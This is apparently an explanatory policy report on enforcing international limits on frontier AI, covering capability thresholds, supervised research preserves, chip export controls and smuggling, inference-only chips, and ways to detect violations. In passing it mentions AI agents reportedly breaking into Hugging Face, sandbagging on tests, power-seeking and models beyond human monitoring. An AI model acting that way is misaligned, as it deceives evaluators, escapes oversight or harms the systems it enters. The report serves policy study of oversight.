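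Red lines would forbid particular uses or behaviours without restricting general intelligence. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to put an international agreement on such lines into effect by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that the signatories did not specify the lines. Many of them had signed a 2024 statement that named autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test) as red lines. No international agreement on red lines appears to be in place as the deadline approaches.

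Recognising a cyberattack is usually easier than deciding whether a model has exceeded human intelligence. But under a rule against cyberattacks, the problem may become apparent only after a model has carried one out. OpenAI's agents arguably did so in July when they broke into Hugging Face.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI can become, and raising the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they want evidence that people can monitor what a model is doing.

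Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). UA.News points out that the proposal gives government no role and sets no penalty for companies that exceed the limit. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to a limit on the computing power used for research, but wants a government agency to set them.

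### Measuring a capability before a model has it

Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage contains $N$ tokens, and the model gave the $i$-th token a probability of $p_i$ before seeing it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better predictions give a lower number.

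OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. The way a model divides text into tokens can alone change its perplexity a lot. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well and could each compress it to 800 bits. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens, it averages 3.2 bits a token and has a perplexity of $2^{3.2}$, or about 9. If the other divides it into 200 tokens, it averages 4 bits a token and has a perplexity of $2^4$, or 16. A regulator could solve this by measuring bits per character, using text that no developer had trained on.

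A limit set relative to human performance would be harder to define with perplexity. Fabien Roger, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even a small version of GPT-3 predicted the next token better than humans did, so models had passed people on this measure while still far below human level at most work. A perplexity limit might also miss gains like those of DeepSeek's R1, because reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting ordinary text.

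Perplexity does have one important advantage for a regulator, which is that developers can forecast it. They train a series of small models and fit a curve such as

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b},$$

where $L$ is the logarithm of perplexity, $C$ is the training compute, and $E$, $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the small models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final result this way from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A regulator could require such a forecast and refuse permission for a run that would cross the limit.

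The forecast is less reliable for a particular skill. OpenAI could also predict GPT-4's performance on some programming problems, but it said other abilities remained hard to predict. The constants apply only to the training method that produced them, and a regulator would worry most about a new method.

Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by testing each copy of a model that developers routinely save during training, and stopping the run if a copy reaches a warning level set below the legal limit. The gap between the warning level and the legal limit would have to allow for whatever the model might learn before the next test, whatever post-training might add, sandbagging, and abilities the testers hadn't thought to look for. A cautious regulator might therefore set the warning level below the capabilities of existing models.

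### Scientific preserves and joint laboratories

A government could instead forbid advanced training except in a few supervised places. Writing in Mint in October 2026, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested such places as a supplement to a plan for ending the production of chips that can train frontier models. They described "internationally governed scientific preserves" where researchers could use those chips for declared, transparent work, but did not say who would run the preserves.

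Forbidding research without providing a place for it can push it into less visible forms. Herzog and Parson describe this in climate engineering, where funders avoided large programmes. A few small experiments went ahead anyway through private money, unclear rules or concealed intentions, and produced more opposition than knowledge.

Smallpox research already works somewhat like a reserve. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may hold the live virus. A World Health Organization committee reviews their research proposals, and the organization's inspectors visit both sites. But these controls do not cover every possible source of the virus. In 2014 American officials found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. Two years later, Canadian researchers made horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA, which suggested that a skilled team could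 make smallpox without access to either laboratory.

One model for governing an AI preserve is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which gives each member state one vote and must publish its results or make them generally available. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more restrictive model, in which a joint laboratory would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits.

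A single laboratory would end the race between companies, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever controlled it. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, in which an international authority would own the most dangerous facilities and have the exclusive right to research atomic explosives. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs while everyone else submitted to inspection, and that no country could veto punishment for violations. China might have similar objections to a joint laboratory if American companies kept their best models.

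The United States and China could each have a veto over experiments, as they would over monitored training runs in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. That would protect each from projects that favoured the other, but it would also let either block useful work. Smaller countries might want a say as well, since they would share the danger.

The site is also a problem, because the host government could seize the chips. A training run as large as Grok 4's would take 100 days on about

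$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 145{,}000\ \text{H100s}.$$

Whoever took over such a preserve could start a frontier run immediately. Dividing the chips equally between two countries would double the time either would need for that run, which might give others a chance to respond. A much smaller preserve would be safer. About 290 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. That would be enough to study methods for making models safer, but probably not enough to study the dangers that appear only in frontier models.

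Members would also have to agree on who receives the results. CERN's openness suits particle physics, where few people can use a discovery to threaten anyone. In AI, publishing a more efficient training method would weaken a compute cap everywhere. The restriction regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) would therefore forbid research that increases general capabilities or makes it easier to train across many sites. A preserve could do such research and keep it secret, but secrecy would make outsiders suspicious. Or it could publish only its safety findings, but some of those would still help developers build more capable models, because a model is easier to improve when they understand how it works.

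Preventing the theft of a trained model is more manageable. A model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. If the preserve's network let out no more than one gigabyte a day, copying the model out would take more than two years. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of that size would still need almost seven months. Guards would also have to search people for storage devices, since a model that size fits on a pocket-sized drive.

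Methods are much harder to contain, because a researcher can remember the main idea behind a better training procedure and take it to another employer or government. Inspectors who watch declared chips cannot rule out that someone is using the method elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes this point about secret data centres, where researchers could develop new algorithms and train with them. The preserve could limit how many people saw each method, or restrict where they worked afterwards, though that would make good researchers harder to recruit.

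Deleting models after each experiment would reduce the risk of theft, but a regime's members might not agree to this. In 1996 the World Health Organization's member states recommended destroying the last smallpox stocks in 1999. They have repeatedly postponed the decision, partly because some scientists still want the virus for research, and the United States and Russia have kept their stocks.

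## Controlling the supply of AI chips

Governments that cannot watch an activity directly often control something it depends on. Drug agencies restrict the chemicals that go into methamphetamine, and nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. The method works best when the input is physical, comes from few suppliers and has no good substitute. If the input has many other uses, restricting it also affects lawful users, so the government has to decide how much ordinary business it is willing to disrupt.

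### Nuclear export controls

Producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon. In May 1974 India exploded a device whose plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting the next year to agree on common rules for nuclear sales. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments.

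The group keeps two lists. The first covers items made for nuclear work, such as reactors, fuel and equipment for enriching uranium. The second covers dual-use goods such as special steels, vacuum pumps and precision machine tools. The group added it in 1992, after inspectors learned how much of Iraq's secret weapons programme had come from ordinary industrial suppliers. Members agree to check what a buyer intends before they license a sale, but each government enforces the rules through its own law, and the group can make exceptions. It made a large exception in 2008, when it opened civilian nuclear trade to India at the urging of the United States.

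American pressure on suppliers had some early success. In the 1970s France dropped plans to sell plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea never built a bomb, but Pakistan turned to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor to a European enrichment company. He went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan then bought parts from European firms, often piece by piece, and many of the parts weren't on any control list. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could probably make a nuclear weapon.

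Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. For the Libyan order, his network had parts made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai, both outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In October 2003 American and British intelligence led officials to a ship carrying thousands of those parts, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. After years of buying equipment, it still had no working enrichment plant. Export controls probably delayed Libya, which had few skilled engineers, much more than they delayed Pakistan. In 2014 the physicist R. Scott Kemp argued that many countries could build simple centrifuges without foreign help, in which case controls on equipment can at best delay them.

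The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* mainly credits American military protection with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It counts five nuclear-armed states when the non-proliferation treaty was ratified and four more since (South Africa also built weapons, then dismantled them). Protection does reduce demand for nuclear weapons, but it doesn't explain why Libya never built one. Libya wanted a bomb but couldn't get the equipment it had bought to work.

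### Where AI chips come from

AI chips are much harder to make than centrifuges. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which several stages each have one dominant company. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote the paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

| Link | What happens there | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
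| Lithography machines | Extreme ultraviolet light prints the finest circuits | One: ASML, in the Netherlands |
| Fabrication | Factories turn silicon wafers into processors | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced ones |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks of memory feed data to the processor | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Processor and memory go onto a shared base | TSMC dominates, with no rival of similar scale |
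| Servers | Assemblers add power, cooling and networking | Roughly a dozen large firms and many small ones |

Some links in the supply chain depend on even narrower ones. According to the Mint article, ASML gets its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss, and each finished machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Fithian, who co-wrote the Mint article, told Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that China has come closest to building the whole chain at home but still needs foreign components. China also has leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths.

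A handful of governments could therefore stop production of advanced AI chips at almost any of the first four links in the supply chain, if they agreed to. Servers are harder to control because finished machines pass through distributors, resellers and cloud companies before anyone switches them on. Most known smuggling happens after the machines are finished.

Few plans make full use of these bottlenecks. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two included caps on chip production or export controls on chipmaking equipment. One of the two was by Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap.

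### Export controls and smuggling

The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. It imposed the restrictions in October 2022 because, according to the historian Chris Miller, the National Security Council had concluded that those chips would drive progress in AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* cites his account and notes that many experts at the time thought AI progress depended mostly on more data, parameters and computing time.

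The rules set limits on a chip's performance, and Nvidia designed chips to fit under them. It released the A800, a modified version of an older chip, in November 2022 and the H800 in 2023. The H800 calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on about two thousand H800s. After the government tightened the rules to cover such chips in 2023, Nvidia produced the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. Running a trained model, known as inference, often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so the H20 was good at it. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticised the controls for concentrating on training while inference was becoming more important.

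The US has since both tightened and loosened its controls. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. A long restriction is harder to sustain when a supplier country earns money from exceptions.

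Nobody knows how many restricted AI chips have been smuggled into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 arrived in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers obtained at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the United States tightened export controls in April 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of chips. In March 2026 it charged three people with scheming to divert servers through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. Prosecutors say the accused set out dummy servers for auditors to count.

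The middle estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 alone exceeds the roughly 100,000 that Fithian gives as a minimum for training GPT-6 Astra, although the smuggled chips were older and went to many buyers. But Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, attribute only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, and Fithian says the whole country has less hardware than OpenAI. ChinaTalk also says Chinese developers are short of chips. The controls seem to have limited China's total computing power without preventing Chinese companies from competing.

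A worldwide production halt would hinder smugglers more than these controls do. Smugglers can now buy chips from an enormous legal market and divert them. If nobody were making new training chips, smugglers would have to get them from existing owners, who would find it hard to replace what they sold.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips to run approved models. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones became available. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause for about ten years, provided each can check on the other.

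In the Mint article, Fithian and his co-authors, Barry Eichengreen and Wesley Holliday, leave policymakers to decide whether a pause is desirable. Krueger (2026), another author of the report, calls for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. He presents inference-only chips as a way to get one without trusting China or wrecking the American economy. Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI.

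A hardwired pause has one clear advantage over a pause that only monitors how people use their chips: it would shrink the stock of chips that can train. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the old frontier faster. If its stock of training chips grows tenfold, for example, a secret run that would have taken 100 days takes ten. The regime in *The Closing Window* would send new chips to monitored data centres, so each delivery would make this problem worse.

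#### Can a chip be limited to inference?

When a chip runs a model, it calculates forwards from the text to the next token. During training, it also works backwards to find how each weight should change, updates the weights and shares the changes with thousands of other chips. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations used in training. This is difficult because working backwards uses mostly the same kind of arithmetic as working forwards.

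*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away. It warns that some existing inference chips could probably be repurposed for training without much effort, and cites a programmer who did so with Amazon's Inferentia. Designers would have to make new chips deliberately bad at training, and even then a determined government might work for years to get around the limits. Chips that can only perform operations in a fixed order may be harder to repurpose.

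The most secure approach is to build an approved model's weights into the chip's circuits. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites reports that the start-up Taalas built a small Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, into a chip in February 2026, with a claimed speed of 17,000 tokens a second, and that the chipmaker AMD bought the company in August. At the same density, the largest Llama 3.1 model would fill about fifty chips.

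Today a company that buys hardwired chips risks owning an outdated model within months. Eichengreen and his co-authors expect a pause to reduce that risk to nothing by keeping models current for longer. They acknowledge that regulation would be needed, because a pause could also give the developers of the approved models a lasting monopoly. Regulators would need to choose those models carefully, since a model built into silicon can't be retrained if it turns out to be dangerous. *The Closing Window* treats running today's models as acceptable, but says that even small clusters would need monitoring if they could run catastrophically dangerous ones.

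Inference-only chips could still help someone train in secret. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into having the model attempt tasks, which is inference. A cheater could generate attempts on approved chips, then use a hidden cluster to update a copy of the model. This would work less well as the copy diverged from the model generating the attempts, but the hidden cluster could be smaller than the total training FLOP suggests.

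#### Finding the existing chips

Fithian expects paper trails to make a census of AI chips fairly easy, because the chips are expensive and companies record them when they buy them, sell them and deduct them from their taxes. A business that hid $10 million of computers from the American tax authorities would lose a valuable deduction. This is a good argument about ordinary companies in the United States, but it is much weaker for a government hiding its own chips or for buyers of smuggled ones.

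Krueger says the group's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. With 20.2 million chips in the world, that would leave about 20,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but would still miss about a million, or 5% of the total. That is about fifty times the number of missing chips implied by Krueger's figure, though the two may not be comparable, since a government with legal powers can find chips that outside researchers can't.

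Whether 20,000 missing chips would matter depends on what the regime is meant to prevent. According to Fithian, training Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A hidden cluster of 20,000 similar chips would need at least 20 to 30 months to match it, so it would be a poor way to get ahead of the frontier. But even if its chips were only as fast as H100s, the same cluster would need about a day and a half to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

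#### Replacing the old stock

Making enough new chips may take less time than designing them. In 2025, forecasters expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow tenfold every two years. If factories could keep up that pace, inference-only chips would match the capacity of the existing stock about seven months after production began. Adding the one to four years that Scher and Thiergart allow for development gives a total of roughly one and a half to four and a half years. That is probably optimistic, because it assumes that factories switch to new designs without losing output and that customers get no additional chips in the meantime.

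For up to nearly half of a ten-year pause, then, safety could depend on controlling the old chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that many chips already in circulation cannot provide attestation, or secure proof of what they are running, and expects them to stay in use for a substantial time. Newer chips could be built to slow down or shut off unless someone renews their licences. Inspectors would have to verify that nobody was training with the rest, and Fithian says the tools for that are still in development.

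Owners would also want compensation. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, 20.2 million chips would cost around $630 billion, though they would be worth less than that because many are old. A government that confiscated them without paying would face years of lawsuits.

### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of any chip-based agreement into three problems: ensuring that new chips go only to monitored facilities, finding existing chips that owners haven't declared, and preventing anyone from using chips inside the monitored facilities to break the agreement. Solving the first makes the second easier, because inspectors then have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

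For each policy, they look for an enforcement breaking point, which is the compute threshold or facility size below which the policy stops working. They find a numerical value only for hidden chips.

| Sub-problem | Policy | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | Track every new chip and block transfers | No fixed size, though small thefts are easier |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | Halt factories that inspectors cannot track | No figure; fails once small secret factories can make useful chips |
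| Detecting hidden capacity | Search for sites that nobody is disguising | About 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Detecting hidden capacity | Search for deliberately disguised sites | Even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents may escape |
| Preventing escape from control | Monitor each chip, or cut the power | No fixed size, though costs rise as the threshold falls |

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from satellite images. A site that large draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container. The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from one open-source computer program, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites than this program can.

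The table below converts facility size into training time, assuming, as before, that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Its columns use three thresholds from proposed bans: 10²⁴ FLOP from Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ from Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ from separate plans by Andrea Miotti's group and Anthony Aguirre.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
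|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly easy to enforce against hidden sites, because only a very large site could complete such a run in a useful time. But it would permit runs twice the size of Grok 4's. The lowest limit would be much harder to enforce, since a site too small for satellites to recognise could exceed it within a month. Better training methods give regulators a reason to choose the lower limits.

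The analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Problems in either area could cause a regime to fail well before it became technically unworkable.

### How chips differ from fissile material

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors must account for small amounts. A frontier training run needs many thousands of chips, so losing a few crates would hardly matter. Plutonium made in the 1960s still works in a weapon, but most AI chips fail or become uneconomic within several years, so a production halt slowly reduces the computing power available to a cheater. Chips kept switched off in storage would last longer.

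Chip controls also benefit from how hard chip factories are to copy. A. Q. Khan could have parts for uranium centrifuges made in ordinary workshops, but an engineer who stole ASML's designs for chipmaking machines would still need the company's suppliers and years of practice. It is therefore unlikely that anyone could soon set up a secret source of frontier chips, even with a government's help.

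In other ways chips are much harder to control. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses and governments own most of it, whereas private companies own most AI chips and the same chip can train a frontier model, answer a customer's questions or help design a drug. Chips also give off no radiation for a detector to pick up. The nuclear suppliers began coordinating when only six countries had tested a bomb and few others could make the material for one. An AI regime would begin with more than 20 million chips already sold, and the countries whose companies own the most chips would have to help enforce it.

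## Detecting violations

Before a government gives up something its rivals might secretly keep, it will ask how it can verify that they are complying. Evidence of a violation has to come from a source the violator doesn't control and arrive early enough for the other parties to react.

### Soviet whaling

The 1946 whaling treaty left each government to inspect its own ships and report its own catches. Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left nearly 180,000 of them unreported, according to *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham). The gap was widest in the Antarctic, where *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) counted at least 338,336 whales killed and 185,778 reported. The fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks there but reported 2,710.

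State inspectors sailed with the Soviet whaling fleets and knew about the illegal killing. In 1966, inspectors on one North Pacific fleet recorded that 4,391 of its 6,006 kills broke the rules. Two years later, inspectors on the same fleet penalised crews for taking undersized sperm whales, and the catch fell behind the state's production target. Officials in Moscow told the inspectors to help the captains meet the target, and the illegal killing continued. Crews who met their targets earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salaries.

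The false reports also led the International Whaling Commission to make bad rules. Soviet fleets reported many undersized female sperm whales as males, so the commission thought whalers were killing too many males. It lowered the minimum length to encourage whalers to take more females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

Outsiders had plenty of clues that the Soviet Union was misreporting its catch. It kept four fleets in the Antarctic to catch a quota that two could have filled. Soviet fleets returned two numbered tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but reported that they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. Holt and his colleagues found the Soviet figures so strange that they left most of them out of their analysis. But the commission had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, and Norway feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union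 out.

Norway first proposed international whaling observers in 1954. The Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, delayed them until 1972, when the two countries began exchanging observers. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat, and some Japanese observers went along with illegal catches, but large-scale Soviet cheating still stopped.

Observers may have made Japanese reports more honest too. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) compared Japanese and Soviet records of female sperm whales killed in the North Pacific. In 1968 and 1969, Japanese fleets reported that 97% of the females they killed were at least 11.6 metres long, the legal minimum. In the secret Soviet records, the figure was 7%. In 1973 and 1974, with observers aboard, the Japanese figure was about 12%. By then a lower minimum length had also given crews less reason to lie, so observers may not account for the whole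 drop.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the time of the signing. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later estimated that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons, some 40,000 of them in his organisation, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. These are one official's figures, but even a much smaller programme would have been a lot to keep secret.

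In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found that plausible, and outsiders had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in its Biopreparat network, defected to Britain in 1989.

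The United States and Britain protested privately about the Soviet biological weapons programme in May 1990. According to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Alibek delivered the written Soviet denial to the deputy foreign minister, who said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Inspections might not have settled the matter, because a factory can use much the same equipment to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Both arguments have come up again in the debate over AI.

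### Nuclear tests and CFC-11

Nuclear tests are easier to detect than AI training because an explosion sends signals across borders. The 1996 treaty banning such tests provides for 321 monitoring stations, most of which are now operating. Of these, 170 measure vibrations in the ground, 11 detect sound in the oceans and 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air. The other 80 sample the air for radioactive traces.

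The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton, under a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's. More than 20 stations recorded the vibrations, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada found radioactive xenon. Vibrations can show that an explosion took place, but radioactive traces are the best proof that it was nuclear, and the network found none after the 2009 test.

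Very small nuclear tests may escape detection. In 2019 an American intelligence chief said that Russia was probably conducting some, but offered no public proof. On-site inspections could help resolve such disputes, but they cannot begin until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force, and nine of the countries that must ratify it first have not done so.

CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, shows the value of measurements that governments don't control. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, required countries to end production by 2010, and they reported that they almost had. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed from air samples that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. The next year Matt Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase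 to eastern China. Investigators from an environmental group had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheap.

China began a crackdown, and global emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019. But scientists took more than five years to report the violation, and they had too few stations to locate all of it. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, which recovers over decades, but an AI developer could train several generations of models in the same time.

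### How much to look for, and how soon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets goals for how much missing nuclear material it must be able to detect and how quickly. The amount, called a significant quantity, is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The deadline depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. The agency aims to detect a diversion within a month if the material is nearly ready to use, three months if it is in spent reactor fuel, and a year if it is low-enriched uranium.

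Repeated checks can add up to a good chance of detection. If inspectors have a chance $p$ of finding a violation each month, and the months are independent, their chance of finding it within $n$ months is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A detection method with a 10% chance of catching a violation each month has a 47% chance of catching it within six months and a 72% chance within twelve, and takes 22 months to reach 90%. Five independent methods, each with the same monthly chance, would together have a 41% chance in the first month and a 96% chance within six.

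Detection methods are often less independent than they look. Soviet inspectors, captains and ministry officials all worked under the same production target, so adding Soviet inspectors would have achieved little.

An AI regime would need similar goals. If it banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could finish one in 29 days, and inspectors with a 10% chance of finding the site each month would probably miss it. A site with 100 H100s would take 289 days, which would raise their chance to 63% if the smaller site were as easy to find, but it would almost certainly be harder. Inspectors would also need to find the site well before the run finished, to leave time for a response.

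### Finding the data centres

Companies usually announce their largest data centres, and satellites can confirm where they are. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced many more chips to their owners, but that doesn't establish where the chips are.

Smaller sites are harder to recognise because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a 2,000-square-metre building but need large cooling towers or chillers. Only about 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the cooling units would look like those on 43% of American commercial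 buildings.

Electricity records have a similar limit, because cryptocurrency mines and large cold stores draw power steadily day and night, just as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to run about 100 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts. They would also need electricity companies to cooperate, and a cheating government could tell its companies not to.

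The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let a country request a challenge inspection of a suspicious, undeclared facility in another country. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to request short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever used it. Governments may hesitate to accuse a powerful partner even when they have evidence, as Norway did over whaling.

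Whistleblowers can report violations that satellites can't detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Such offers might have persuaded someone like Pasechnik to come forward sooner, though people in a closed country may never hear of them.

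### Checking what happens inside

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what the chips are being used for. They could compare power use and network traffic with the owner's records, or rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the results match. They could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. This would hinder training, which requires the groups to exchange updates constantly, much more than answering customers' questions, which requires little communication between groups.

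Ideally, the chips themselves would report what they run. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes this as insecure on current chips, because their owners might include governments with the skill to tamper with them. It also describes research on checking workloads as early-stage. If the checks fail, inspectors can have the chips switched off and verify that they stay off, which is simple and reliable but prevents anyone from using them.

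Choussat and Khoja, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, think a slowdown could begin with existing technology. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), they propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of computing use. The inspectors could also question employees and use AI to search the logs for possible violations. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, which means much of the evidence already exists.

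There are good precedents for permanent inspectors. The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Soviet and American officers also inspected each other's missile bases under arms control treaties, although counting missiles is much easier than judging whether an experiment breaks a rule.

Inspectors still depend on their hosts for information and access. Ivashchenko and Clapham quote the supervisor of two American observers at Japanese coastal whaling stations between 1976 and 1986, who said that companies lied to the observers about when catches would arrive and sent them to stations hundreds of miles away. The observers were lucky to see half the whales landed in a season. Inspectors of AI training would need to be able to search records and enter rooms without asking first.

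Whole-lab inspection is probably the quickest way to check known companies, but it cannot detect unknown ones. Choussat and Khoja expect chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to reveal any large hidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident because they expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
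| Declarations and sales records | Usable now | Owners can leave chips out |
| Satellite images | Usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts | Miss small or disguised sites |
| Electricity records | Usable now where suppliers cooperate | Other industries look similar |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now | Someone has to know and talk |
| Resident inspectors with access to records | Usable now if governments agree | Cover only known laboratories |
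| Switching chips off | Usable now | Stops lawful work too |
| Rerunning work or limiting connections | Needs research | Unproven against a determined state |
| Chips that report their own activity | Needs research and probably new chips | Owners may tamper with them |

### Limits on research

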